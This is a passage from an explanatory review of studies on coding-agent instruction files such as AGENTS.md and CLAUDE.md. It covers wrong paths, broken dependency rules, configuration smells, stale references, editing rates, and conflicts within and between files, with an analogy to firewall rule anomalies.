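Some of the original errors were small, such as `skill.md` for a file that someone had already renamed `SKILL.md`. Others were references to folders from a planned layout that nobody had built, or to files that seem to have been invented. For 27 of the 76 real errors, a file with the same name existed elsewhere in the repository, so an agent might find the right one by searching.

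The second prediction probably holds too. Missing paths turned up in 28 percent of the projects. If about two-fifths of these projects have a real error, as the sample suggests, then 12 percent of all the projects name a path that does not exist. The figure would be higher if projects with several missing paths are more likely to have a real error, or if it also counted commands. But it would be lower if it included files too short to mention any paths.

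### Rules that the code already breaks

Dependency rules were wrong more often than paths. A typical dependency rule forbids the code that draws the screen from using the database directly. Code uses import statements to bring in other code, so Ghimire and Damian could test such a rule by searching for the imports it forbids.

The researchers first searched the instruction files for sentences with words such as "never" or "must not" near words such as "import", which produced 1,645 candidates. A language model selected the dependency rules and translated each into a list of the folders it covered, any exceptions, and the forbidden folders or libraries. The first author reviewed every translation. Of the 357 dependency rules found, 176 could be checked. The rest could not, often because they named parts of the system that matched no particular folder. Splitting sentences that contained several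 rules and removing duplicates left 184 rules from 115 projects.

An ordinary program then read the imports in the production code, both at the commit that introduced the rule and in early 2026. It flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day they were written. Human review confirmed 33 of these, or 18 percent of all the rules. For most of the other 18, the translation had left out an exception or otherwise differed from what the rule's author meant. In a sample of 40 rules that the program had passed, the first author found 5 that the code broke, so the true share is probably higher than 18 percent.

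In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every forbidden import was older than the project's first instruction file, so the code already broke the rule when someone wrote it. AI drafting does not seem to be the main explanation, since 24 of the 33 came from commits with no visible trace of an agent. Of the 51 flagged rules, 50 were still broken at the end of the study. The program found only four rules that the code followed at first and broke later, so the first prediction holds by a wide margin for dependency rules.

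These rules come from a small minority of projects, but results from Cai and colleagues suggest the problem is wider. They followed 160 changes to rules of many kinds, mostly in files for the editor Cursor and similar tools, and measured compliance over the five commits before and after each change. Average compliance was 49.1 percent before the change, 76.0 percent at the commit that made it and 72.1 percent afterwards. Developers evidently fix some of the code when they add a rule, but the code still violates many rules in places on the day they are added.

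### Is a broken rule an error or a goal?

A rule that the code breaks may still be what its author wanted. One project in Ghimire and Damian's study forbids imports of Material UI, a library of ready-made interface components, and adds that the team is "actively removing" it. The code had 132 such imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. The rule correctly states a goal that the project is getting closer to.

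Rules about outside libraries were wrong when written somewhat more often (14 of 58) than rules about a project's own parts (19 of 126). This fits the idea that many library rules record a move from one library to another, though the difference could be due to chance.

Other cases are harder to interpret. One project forbids `encoding/json`, Go's standard library for the JSON data format, in its business code. That code imported the library 107 times when the rule was new and the same number of times at the end of the study. The team may be planning a replacement that it hadn't started during the short study. It may also have given up on the rule, or have exceptions in mind that nobody wrote down.

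Suppose a rule forbids `encoding/json`, and an agent has to add a function to a file that already imports it. If the rule is a goal, the new function should use the replacement, and the old imports can stay for now. If the team has abandoned the rule, following it only makes the file inconsistent. If the rule's author believed that the code already complied, the agent has found a mistake and should report it. The project's history may help the agent tell which case applies. A falling number of forbidden imports suggests a migration, while new ones from the project's main developers suggest that the rule no longer matters. But the agent has to think to check the history, and a recent rule has little of it.

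A stated reason would often settle the question, but Zarzycki found that 74.0 percent of directives (rules and other statements with binding force) came without one. Research on software architecture distinguishes the architecture a team wants (prescriptive) from the one it has (descriptive). Ghimire and Damian point out that instruction files mix the two in one list. They recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For the orders service, the line could read: "Use 4-space indentation in new files. Older files in `src/db/` use two spaces; leave them as they are."

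The shorter original is better described as incomplete than false. It becomes a misconfiguration if, for instance, it leads the agent to reindent all of `src/db/` during a small repair.

New code rarely broke the rules. Ghimire and Damian examined 7,480 later commits to code that a rule covered and confirmed that 14 of them added a forbidden import. These were 5 of the 1,728 commits with a visible trace of an agent and 9 of the 5,752 others. The rate for agents is about 1.8 times as high, but with so few cases the difference may be chance. The small totals are consistent with people and agents treating the rules as goals for new code, but they are weak evidence that anyone consulted the rules, because many commits may have had no reason to import the forbidden code.

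### Six smells, and whether they are faults

Paths and imports are easy to check because each is either right or wrong. Much of the advice on instruction files concerns qualities with no definite right answer, such as length. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) turns this advice into a catalogue of configuration smells, which are visible patterns that often signal a deeper problem but do not prove a fault.

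The researchers searched Google for good and bad practices in these files, examined the first 30 results and kept 14 documents, six of them from well-known companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. One researcher marked every sentence about a practice to avoid, and a second checked the marks. Two team members then grouped similar sentences into six smells. They dropped a seventh, secret keys in the file, because it is not specific to agents. They also read 17 relevant pull-request discussions, which added no new smells.

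The team then looked for these smells in the instruction files of 100 popular repositories. They detected two of the smells by counting lines or commits. For the other four, they gave each file to a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a separate prompt for each smell, and the first author reviewed every hit.

| Smell | Meaning | Detection | Files flagged | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
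| Lint Leakage | Style rules that automatic tools already enforce | Model | 62 | 58 | 93% |
| Context Bloat | Too much text | 200 lines or more | 42 | – | – |
| Skill Leakage | Instructions that only a few tasks need | Model | 35 | 29 | 82% |
| Conflicting Instructions | Lines that contradict each other | Model | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Init Fossilization | A generated first draft that nobody revised | Only one commit | 24 | – | – |
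| Blind Reference | A pointer with no explanation of what it leads to | Model | 16 | 14 | 87% |

dos Santos and colleagues report at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files. Their total of 207 hits includes 24 that the first author rejected, and the figure of 91 files probably includes some of these too. They did not report how many cases the model missed.

They also did not measure whether the smells harm an agent's work. Conflicting Instructions is the clearest fault. In the project Inkline, one section of the file puts new components in `packages/ui/components` and another puts them in `packages/components`, so an agent cannot follow both. The model detected this smell less reliably than any other.

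Skill Leakage and Context Bloat mainly make the agent read more than it needs. The file for Quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, explains how to add support for another operating system. Those instructions may be correct, but most sessions don't need them. The 200-line limit for Context Bloat comes from Anthropic's advice and does not separate good files from bad ones. Of the files flagged for Conflicting Instructions, 81 percent were also over the limit, but longer files have more pairs of lines that can conflict. A Blind Reference is a minor problem if the document exists, since the agent can open it, though it may waste time on an irrelevant document or ignore an important one.

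Lint Leakage is the most common smell and the most debatable. A linter is a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. If the orders service has one that enforces indentation, the line about four spaces is redundant but true, and it may help the agent avoid a failed check. If the project has no linter, the line may be the only place the agent can learn the preferred style. The detection prompt contained only the text of the instruction file, so the model could not determine which case applied. The maintainers of Google's `adk-python` later moved their style section into a skill file, which dos Santos and colleagues take as support for the smell. The move shows that the maintainers agreed with the advice, but not that the section had done harm.

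The measure of Init Fossilization is the least convincing, because a short, accurate file may need no second commit. Zarzycki also found that projects whose instructions showed signs of automatic generation edited them about as often as other projects did. The catalogue is useful as a list of things to check, but the 91 percent figure mainly shows that popular projects don't follow current advice, and the fault could lie with the projects or with the advice.

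### Vague and missing instructions

Zarzycki classified only 3.5 percent of directives as vague, but 40.5 percent of repositories had at least one vague directive. Cai and colleagues give "write secure code" as an example of a rule that is hard for a model to follow, and recommend a concrete replacement such as "always use parameterized queries", a standard defence against attacks on databases. Developers in their sample seldom changed security rules, but 62 percent of the changes they did make were deletions, which Cai and colleagues suggest is because abstract rules had proved unhelpful. The evidence is thin, because there were only about 20 changes and a team might also delete a rule when another tool takes over the job.

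Whether an instruction is vague depends on the case. "Run the tests before every commit" is clear for nearly every code change, but it may be unclear whether the rule applies to a commit that only corrects a comment. A single odd case hardly justifies a longer rule, since the harness loads the extra words in every session.

To count missing instructions, researchers need a standard for what a file should contain. Zietsman (2026), in *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, proposes one. "Governance prompt" is Zietsman's term for text that sets out what an agent may do and what counts as a correct result. The standard has five parts:

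- a definition of success, so that the agent can tell when it has finished;
- criteria for judging the quality of its own work;
- limits on what it may do;
- different treatment for different kinds of data, such as verified facts and guesses;
- a final check before anyone accepts the result.

Three language models scored 34 AGENTS.md files from GitHub, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each part. Final checks were the most common part, with an average of 0.70, probably because many files contain test commands. Rules for different kinds of data were the rarest, at 0.34. The orders service would fit this pattern, since it requires tests before a commit but has no rules for different kinds of data.

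The overall rates are much less reliable. Of all the scores (34 files, each scored by three models), 37 percent were below 2.5 out of 5, which Zietsman counts as incomplete. But Claude put 50 percent of the files below that line and Gemini only 15 percent, and the description of the method sets the line at 3.0. The file with the highest score was Zietsman's own, presumably written with similar principles in mind. Above all, the scores show whether a part is present, not whether an agent needs it. A coding agent in a project with thorough tests may do well without a rule about verified facts and guesses, while the orders service's file could score full marks without mentioning that the tests need a running database. Yang and colleagues' reviewers knew their projects, so they were better placed to notice such a gap.

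Zietsman also found files that did little more than point to another document. VS Code's AGENTS.md refers to the project's Copilot instructions, and FastMCP's is a single line that refers to CLAUDE.md. These files scored 0 on their own, but 2.0 to 3.5 when the models scored the document they pointed to. A pointer does no harm if the harness treats it as an import, but if it is an ordinary sentence, the agent has to open the document itself.

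In the `mark3labs/mcp-go` repository, the pointer led to `openspec/AGENTS.md`, which did not exist. Ghimire and Damian's error rate would not include a case like this, because it leaves out files that only point elsewhere. This could be worse than one wrong path in a long file, because an agent that follows the pointer finds none of the rules the developers meant it to have.

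## How instructions go out of date

An instruction can be correct when it is written and become wrong later, even if nobody edits the file. Engineers who run servers have the same problem and call it drift. With a tool such as Terraform, they declare in a text file which machines should exist and what each may access. The tool compares the declared state with the actual state and makes the changes needed to make them match. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the two can still end up different. A fault during setup can leave a machine without some of its permissions and produce no error. Later, an automatic update may alter a setting, or an engineer may change it by hand in an emergency.

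When an instruction file and the code disagree, either one may be wrong. If somebody renames `src/db/`, the file needs updating, but if somebody indents new code with two spaces against the file's instructions, the code needs fixing, unless the team has changed its mind. With Terraform, the declaration is usually right because it records what the team wants. If an engineer opens a network port to end an outage and the declaration still has it closed, the next run will close it. An ordinary build doesn't compare the instruction file with the code, so the gap between them can grow unnoticed.

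### Three sources of drift

Instructions most obviously go out of date when the code changes. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found an instruction file in Dagu, a job scheduler, that names a function, `runDAGs`, that no longer exists. The developers apparently renamed it when they rewrote the user interface. The Copilot instructions of Microsoft's `pr-metrics` project mention a library, `tsyringe`, that the code no longer uses. Instructions about the layout of the code probably need the most upkeep. In the projects they studied, Cai and colleagues found 37 changes per 100 rules about folder structure, compared with 7 per 100 rules about security practices. But many of these changes added new rules rather than updating old ones.

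A team's practice can also change while the code stays the same. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes a commit to rsyslog, a logging program, with the message "AI support: Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". If the script was still in the project, a search for missing files would not have flagged the old instruction.

Some standing instructions describe a practice but are worded as commands. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages". Whoever wrote that line may only have been describing how the code worked at the time. If the team later switches to a logging library, nothing in the wording shows that the line is out of date.

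Finally, a workaround can stop helping when the model or the harness changes. Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), guidance for developers by one of the company's product managers, lists phrases that people added to get better work from earlier models, such as "Take a deep breath" and "Read every file before making a change". The first is useless to a current model, and the second can make it read far more than the task requires. Warnings about a broken script can also remain after the script is fixed, so agents keep avoiding a problem that no longer exists. Microsoft recommends deleting a workaround in the same pull request that fixes the underlying issue. The advice is plausible, but the article contains no measurements.

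Changes to the harness can make lines redundant too. Zarzycki counted 1,540 popular repositories in which CLAUDE.md defers to AGENTS.md. Now that Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly, many of these pointers are no longer needed, though they are harmless. A new harness release can also change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) kept the model fixed over 35 releases of a harness and found that tokens per task rose by more than 70 percent, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. The study did not test instruction files, but a file tuned to one release may work less well with a later one.

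Some outdated instructions are easier to detect than others. When a function is renamed, an instruction that uses the old name no longer matches anything in the code. A change of practice may be visible in newer code, but someone has to look for it. When a workaround for an old model is no longer needed, nothing in the project shows this, and the only way to find out is to run the agent without it. The best measurements therefore cover instructions that mention names no longer in the code.

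### Counting names that have disappeared

Treude and Baltes used DOCER, a program that Treude had earlier helped to build for finding outdated names in READMEs and project wikis. They applied its search patterns unchanged, to see how well an existing tool works on instruction files. From the dataset of Galster and colleagues they removed empty files and files that only point to another file. They then drew 356 of the remaining 4,420 repositories at random, which gave them 612 instruction files. The procedure has four steps once the program has a copy of the repository:

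1. Extract everything from the current instruction file that looks like the name of something in the code, such as a function, a constant or a file path.
2. Search for each name in the code as it stood when someone first committed the instruction file. The search leaves out READMEs and instruction files, because a name that appears only there proves nothing about the code.
3. Search for the same name in today's code.
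4. Classify the name. It is stale if the code contained it then and does not contain it now, and valid if the code still contains it. If neither search finds it, the program discards it as noise.

For Dagu, DOCER extracts `runDAGs` from the instruction file, finds it in the old code but not in the current code, and marks it as stale. A path that someone invented when writing the file would appear in neither version, so DOCER would count it as noise. DOCER therefore detects only references that have gone out of date, and its results cannot show whether most faults were there from the start.

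The program extracted 29,454 possible names and confirmed 18,048 of them in the older code. Of these, 230 had since disappeared, a stale rate of 1.27 percent. The stale names came from 82 repositories, or 23.0 percent of the sample (95 percent confidence interval, 18.8 to 27.2 percent). CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and Copilot files all had stale rates between 1.0 and 1.4 percent.

One of the researchers then inspected 50 of the stale names by hand and found that 32 (64 percent) were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. Most of the false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. With only 50 cases and a single judge, the true precision could be between about 50 and 76 percent.

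False alarms inflate the 23.0 percent figure, but other features of the method lower it. The program misses names that developers added to the instruction file later if the code they refer to did not exist at the first commit. It also searches for bare text, so a deleted function still counts as valid if its name remains in a comment. It reads only the current instruction file, so it doesn't count stale names that somebody has already fixed. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0 percent as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate.

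If 64 percent of the 230 names are really stale, correcting for false alarms alone leaves about 147, or 0.8 percent of the names checked. If the false alarms are evenly spread, between 15 and 19 percent of the repositories have at least one really stale name. Of the 41,090 path claims that Ghimire and Damian checked, about 420, or 1.0 percent, were true at first and later became wrong. The two studies used different programs and different samples of the same projects, and both found that roughly one reference in a hundred had gone stale.

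### Why stale names occur together

Treude and Baltes found stale names in 82 of 356 repositories, fewer than would be expected if the stale names were scattered at random. The repositories had 51 confirmed names on average (18,048 divided by 356). If each name had a 1.27 percent chance of being stale, independently of the others, a repository with 51 names would have about a 52 percent chance of having no stale ones (0.9873 to the power of 51). About 48 percent of the repositories, or some 170, would have at least one.

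Part of the difference must arise because some repositories have more names than others. If half of the repositories had 10 names and half had 92, the average would still be 51. About 12 percent of the first group and 69 percent of the second would have a stale name, or 41 percent overall. A repository with a long file often has a stale name already, so extra names there add little to the number of repositories affected.

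Real files vary even more than this. Zarzycki treated each repository's main AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set of instructions. The shortest tenth of the sets had at most 163 words, and the longest tenth had at least 3,010. If the number of names varies in the same proportion as the number of words, the expected share is about 35 percent by a rough calculation.

The remaining gap between 35 and 23 percent suggests that stale names cluster. The affected repositories had 2.8 of them on average, compared with 1.4 if errors were evenly spread, and the worst had 20. A single rewrite of the code can remove many names, and some teams maintain their files less well. False alarms may cluster too, for example when the same common word appears in several files. Separating these effects would require knowing the number of names in each repository.

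The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one project. In most projects, DOCER found no stale names. But a developer who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the file, starting with the lines about the same part of the code.

### How long a wrong line stays

Xu and Wu traced how long a few stale lines lasted in large, active projects. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For the next 13 days, a skill file in the project still gave the version as 18 and instructed agents to skip version 19 patterns. In Codex's own repository, an instruction to update a particular document stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days after the developers deleted that document.

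A search for names missing from the project would not have found the Supabase line, because the project still used React and only the version had changed. The Codex line was easier to detect, since a program can check whether a document exists. It still lasted longer than the Supabase line, which suggests that nobody was running such a check, even though the project's developers build a coding agent.

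The 13 and 24 days are examples, not an estimate of how long a typical wrong line lasts. They could be measured because the maintainers eventually corrected both lines. Lines that nobody has corrected may have been wrong for much longer, and all the stale names that Treude and Baltes counted were still in the files when they looked.

### How often anyone edits the files

Several studies use the number of commits to an instruction file to judge how well its owners maintain it. The highest figure for neglect comes from companies. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 private repositories from 27 organisations and found that 73.8 percent of the AI configuration files had never changed after their first commit. However, more than half of the repositories had no usable configuration files, and the researchers tracked changes over time in only 196.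 The study covered about 14 months, so files added near the end had little time to change.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, looked at 6,145 agent configuration files from a scan of 10,008 public repositories. Of these, 58 percent had a single commit. The table shows how widely such figures vary:

| Study | Files counted | Only one commit |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files in company repositories | 74% |
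| Madatha | Agent configuration files in public repositories | 58% |
| *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* | 155 AGENTS.md files | 50% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Instruction files for three tools | 33–41% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 instruction files in very popular projects | 24% |
| Zarzycki | About 6,000 sets of instructions in popular projects | 18% |

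The two highest figures include more than instruction files. Madatha counted everything in the `.claude/` folder, which can hold skills, settings and definitions of helper agents, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues included similar material. The lowest figures come from popular projects, where more people are likely to notice a problem and fix it. Age also matters, and the median file in Madatha's sample was only four months old.

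Madatha tried to account for file age by comparing the monthly commit rates of agent configuration files with those of workflow files, which define a project's automatic checks and releases. The median was 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflow files. Among files created since the start of 2024, the medians were 0.4 and 0.75. These rates include the commit that created each file, which raises the rate more for younger files. A four-month-old file that has never been changed has a rate of 0.25, while an unchanged 17-month-old workflow file has a rate of only 0.06. The real difference in editing is therefore probably larger than the figures suggest, but it doesn't show that the agent files needed more editing than they got.

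The number of commits to an instruction file is a poor measure of whether it is stale. If the orders service keeps its folders and commands, the eight lines in its file can remain correct for years without a second commit. A file with 30 commits can still contain a stale line if all the edits were to other lines. Staleness depends on how the project has changed since someone last checked each line, so a more useful measure would count changes to the code that a line describes since that line was last edited.

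Configuration may help even when people rarely update it. In a second study, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at open-source projects whose first AI programming tools were coding agents. Code complexity rose by 53 percent in projects without AI configuration and by 27 percent in projects with it. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 24 and 14 percent, respectively. The projects with configuration were also more popular and more active, so better general habits may explain the difference. The two complexity estimates are also uncertain enough that the gap between them could be due to chance. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis to test.

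### What the edits change

Commit counts also don't distinguish a corrected typo from a rewritten section. In *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026) propose sorting edits into categories that researchers already use for software maintenance. Corrective changes fix a fault, preventive changes prevent a future one, adaptive changes respond to a change in the environment, perfective changes improve what is there, and additive changes introduce something new. They plan to apply this scheme to more than 10,000 commits and compare the quality of agents' code after each kind of change. So far they have published the plan but no results.

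Cai and colleagues already have results from a smaller set of 511 rule changes, which they sorted by reason:

| Reason for the change | Changes | Added | Modified | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a new part of the project or a new feature of the tool | 150 | 125 | 25 | 0 |
| Supply background knowledge | 134 | 113 | 21 | 0 |
| Keep up with changes in the code | 96 | 30 | 58 | 8 |
| Make the wording clearer | 90 | 32 | 52 | 6 |
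| Correct the AI's mistakes | 32 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Remove obsolete or redundant rules | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 511 | 322 | 163 | 26 |

Almost a fifth of the changes kept the rules in line with the code, so developers do respond to drift, though the figures don't measure how much of it they miss. Only nine changes deleted obsolete or redundant rules, a category that includes rules a better model no longer needs. Such rules may be rare, but more likely people seldom look for them.

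In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 78 percent of developers said that they change rules to correct the AI's errors, but only 6 percent of the recorded changes had that purpose. Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating errors more easily. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is a share of developers and the second is a share of changes. A developer who has corrected one error and added 20 other rules can truthfully report changing rules to correct errors.

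Compliance with a rule peaked at the commit that changed it and had fallen to about 65 percent four and five commits later. Cai and colleagues suggest that outdated rules may contribute to the decline, but a rule is unlikely to go out of date within five commits. Perhaps developers moved on to other work after tidying the relevant code.

### Why files keep growing

In those 511 changes, developers added about 12 rules for every one they deleted. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found the same tendency in 100 later commits to instruction files, which they inspected by hand. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones and at most 19 deleted any. A typical commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while for every tool the median commit deleted fewer than 15. In the company repositories, no project went back to a simpler level of AI configuration, and almost none abandoned it.

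*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) offers an explanation it calls catastrophic remembering. Maintainers can safely delete a line only if they know why it was written, and people forget the reason over time, so a line becomes less likely to be deleted as it ages.

Suppose each commit adds two lines and every existing line has a 5 percent chance of deletion at each commit. The file stops growing at 40 lines, when deletions match additions. Now suppose the chance of deletion falls with age, so that 40 percent of lines are never deleted. Deletions never rise above 1.2 lines per commit, so the file keeps growing by at least 0.8 lines per commit, or 80 lines in 100 commits. In the paper's notation, a file with *A* additions per commit and a permanent share *S*∞ eventually grows by *A* × *S*∞ lines per commit, even if the project and its needs stay the same.

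Removing lines one at a time does not always show which ones are needed. If two lines each prevent the same mistake, removing either one has no effect, so both appear superfluous. If the maintainer then deletes both, the mistake returns. A written reason helps because it shows that the two lines serve the same purpose. In the catastrophic remembering study, Cai and colleagues report that recording the reasons for instructions made them easier to remove later, and agents also followed them better. Most instructions, however, have no stated reason.

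Not every unnecessary line is out of date, but a file that only grows accumulates old lines, and the people who could have judged whether they still apply may have left or forgotten.

### Notes that agents write for themselves

Memory files could go out of date faster than instruction files. When a developer renames a folder, the same commit can correct AGENTS.md, and a reviewer can see whether it does. Claude Code's memory notes are outside the repository, so the commit cannot correct them and the reviewer cannot see them. After a rename, ten developers may have ten sets of notes that mention the old folder. Experiments may leave such notes out. Xu and Wu, for example, switched off Claude Code's automatic memory before they tested how agents respond to stale instructions.

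The closest evidence is about what makes it possible to correct a stored note. *Reclaim Evaluation: A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One* (2026) distinguishes between storing an answer and storing the information behind it. If someone corrects the way a bill was calculated, an agent that kept the individual items can work out the new total, but an agent that kept only the old total can't.

The same reasoning probably applies to notes about code, although the study does not test it on coding agents' memory files. Suppose an agent writes the note "run at most four tests at once" without recording the reason, which is that the test database accepts only four connections. If somebody raises the limit to 20, the agent cannot tell that the note depends on the limit and will keep running four tests at a time. If the note included the reason, the agent could check the database and update the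 number.

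## Conflicts between instructions

Two instructions can both be accurate and up to date and still ask an agent for different things. They conflict when they apply to the same situation and call for different behaviour. Suppose the team behind the orders service adds some lines, a few of them in other files:

| Kind of conflict | Existing line | Added line |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | Run the tests before every commit | Never run the tests yourself; the build server does that |
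| Overlapping scope, different wording | Run the tests before every commit | Run `make test-payments` before committing |
| Exception that hides a general rule | Run the tests before every commit | Skip the tests for small changes |
| Unclear priority | Use 4-space indentation (project file) | Use 2-space indentation (a developer's personal file) |
| Clash on certain tasks | Never edit a script in `migrations/` once it is on the main branch | Do exactly what the task asks |

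The line about `make test-payments` does no harm yet, because an agent can run both commands, but the two lines may come to conflict if someone edits only one. Most of an agent's changes may count as small, so with the exception for small changes, the general rule might almost never apply. The rule about `migrations/` conflicts with "do exactly what the task asks" only in the rare case where a developer asks the agent to correct a script that the live database has already run.

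### The same problem in firewalls

Network engineers have studied conflicts between rules for decades. A firewall decides which packets (small units of network traffic) may pass. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, describe the usual format. Each rule names a protocol, a source address and port, a destination address and port, and an action, which is to accept or deny. The firewall goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches the packet. If no rule matches, it denies the packet. Here is a simplified invented list, in which the asterisk stands for any number:

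```
1. deny    10.0.0.5  to any server
2. accept  10.0.0.*  to any server
3. deny    10.0.0.7  to any server
4. accept  10.0.0.8  to any server
5. accept  anyone    to server A
```

Rule 3 never takes effect, because rule 2 has already accepted everything from 10.0.0.7. This is shadowing, and it lets in a machine that the administrator wanted to keep out. Rule 4 is redundant, since rule 2 has the same effect. Rule 2 is a generalisation of rule 1, and administrators often write exceptions this way on purpose. Rules 1 and 5 are correlated. A packet from 10.0.0.5 to server A matches both, and the firewall denies it only because rule 1 comes first.

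These anomalies have exact definitions. Let P(x) be the set of packets that match rule x, and let x come before y in the list:

| Anomaly | Packets | Actions | Closest match in instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | P(y) lies within P(x) | Different | An exception so broad that it hides the general rule |
| Generalisation | P(x) lies within a larger P(y) | Different | A general rule with a deliberate exception |
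| Correlation | P(x) and P(y) overlap, but neither contains the other | Different | Two rules that clash on certain tasks |
| Redundancy | One set lies within the other | Same | The same rule in two places |

A narrower rule that comes before a broader one is redundant only if no rule between them takes the other action on some of the same packets. Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing and redundancy as errors. They only warn about correlation and generalisation, because the administrator may have intended them.

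For a firewall, direct contradictions and unclear priorities can be classed together. If two rules cover the same packets but take opposite actions, the firewall applies the earlier one, which shadows the later one. *MISCONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT* (2019) explains that this first-match strategy settles overlaps but makes new errors possible, such as shadowing and redundancy. The firewall's behavior is always predictable, but it may not be what the administrator intended.

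### Why prose is harder to check

Al-Shaer and colleagues proved that any two firewall rules are related in exactly one of five ways: their packet sets are equal, one set contains the other, or the rules are correlated, partially disjoint or completely disjoint. The proof starts with rules that have two fields and shows that adding another field never creates a new relation. A program can therefore find every anomaly between two rules by comparing their fields. Their program took at most 240 milliseconds to check 90 rules on a 400 MHz computer. The proof covers only pairs, so it doesn't address cases where two earlier rules together cover every packet matched by a third, though neither does alone.

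An instruction file has no fields that a program can compare. Whether "small changes" includes a one-line repair to the payment code depends on the reader. Instructions can also call for actions other than accept or deny, so a program can't easily tell whether two of them require the same action. A model doesn't stop at the first matching line, so the order of the lines doesn't determine the result.

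The documentation also doesn't make clear which instruction takes priority. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". In an older version, Anthropic wrote that files higher in the hierarchy "take precedence", which would put the company's file above the developer's. But in the same sentence it called those files a foundation for more specific ones to build on, which a reader could easily take to mean that the more specific file takes precedence.

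Even exact rules are hard for people to write. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 administrators to turn a security policy into firewall rules, once for a single firewall (about 40 rules) and once for a network with three (about 90 rules). Among experts, about 8 percent of the rules were anomalous with one firewall and 18 percent with three. The rates were 13 and 26 percent for intermediate administrators, and 27 and 39 percent for beginners. The groups were tiny, and many of the anomalies were harmless redundancies, but every group did worse with three firewalls. Each firewall's rules can be sound on their own and still conflict with another's, as when one firewall blocks traffic that the next is supposed to accept. A project with several instruction files could have the same problem.

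### Several files for one project

Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, sampled 1,000 repositories that had received pull requests from coding agents, half of them above the median number of stars and half below. They found 3,387 instruction files in four formats: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, Copilot instructions and .cursorrules. Of the repositories with at least one of these files, 42.2 percent in the more-starred half and 21.6 percent in the less-starred half had more than one format.

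Those shares amount to about 194 repositories. Shanto and colleagues also report that 231 repositories had both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. By either figure, it is common for a repository to have more than one format.

To compare the content, the researchers sorted the sections of each file into 16 topics, such as testing or code style. They matched sections on the same topic from different formats in the same repository and drew 386 pairs at random. Two people judged each pair and agreed closely:

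| Relation between the two sections | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same guidance in different words | 126 | 32.6% |
| Different guidance that is compatible | 198 | 51.3% |
| Divergent: an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed | 62 | 16.1% |
| Contradictory: an agent could not follow both | 0 | 0.0% |

The study found no contradictions, but its method could have missed some. It treated `pnpm install` in one file and `npm install` in the other as guidance that differs without contradicting, though many developers would call that a contradiction. It also never compared sections on different topics, or two lines in the same file. Dos Santos and colleagues did look within single files and confirmed contradictions in 16 of 100, although only 57 percent of their detector's warnings were correct.

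The 16.1 percent, however, probably overstates the number of real conflicts. Only 186 of the 386 pairs (48.2 percent) applied to the same part of the project. Another 193 applied to different folders or components, and the scope of 7 was unclear. A repository's website and server may need different test commands, in which case their instructions should differ. Shanto and colleagues don't report how many of the 62 divergent pairs shared a scope. If divergence was equally common in both groups, about 30 did, or 8 percent of all pairs.

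Their main example is Dawarich, an application that records where its user has been. Its AGENTS.md has agents check JavaScript formatting with a program called Prettier. Its CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome, for JavaScript and style sheets, with an option that rewrites the files. An agent could run both commands, so the instructions don't strictly contradict each other. But if the two programs disagree about a line, code that Biome has rewritten will fail Prettier's check.

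An agent's behavior in Dawarich also depends on which files its harness loads. Claude Code by default loads only CLAUDE.md here and Codex only AGENTS.md, so neither model receives conflicting instructions. However, two colleagues who use different tools may keep reformatting each other's code. Copilot loads both files, so its model receives the conflicting instructions. Deleting one of the files isn't always safe, because in half of the pairs of sections that Shanto and colleagues examined, each section contained compatible guidance that the other lacked.

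### How the files grow apart

The formats also differ in when people edit them. Shanto and colleagues traced changes to 448 instruction files through 943 pull requests. For CLAUDE.md, 65.2 percent of changes came in a pull request that also changed code. For AGENTS.md, 52.5 percent of changes were unconnected to any code change or agent failure. For Copilot instructions, 48.2 percent of changes came within 14 days of an agent's pull request that had failed or needed heavy review.

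These patterns suggest that two files could diverge if a developer updates only one. For example, a developer who replaces Prettier with Biome might update CLAUDE.md in the same pull request and leave AGENTS.md for later. Finding the matching section takes some effort because files in the two formats usually cover the same topics under different headings. In the median pair, 93 percent of the topics but only 27 percent of the headings appeared in both files.

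Shanto and colleagues did not test whether editing habits cause divergence. Their data come from a collection of agents' pull requests, which omits changes that people made directly. In a project where agents open pull requests every day, a failure in the two weeks before an edit may be unrelated to it.

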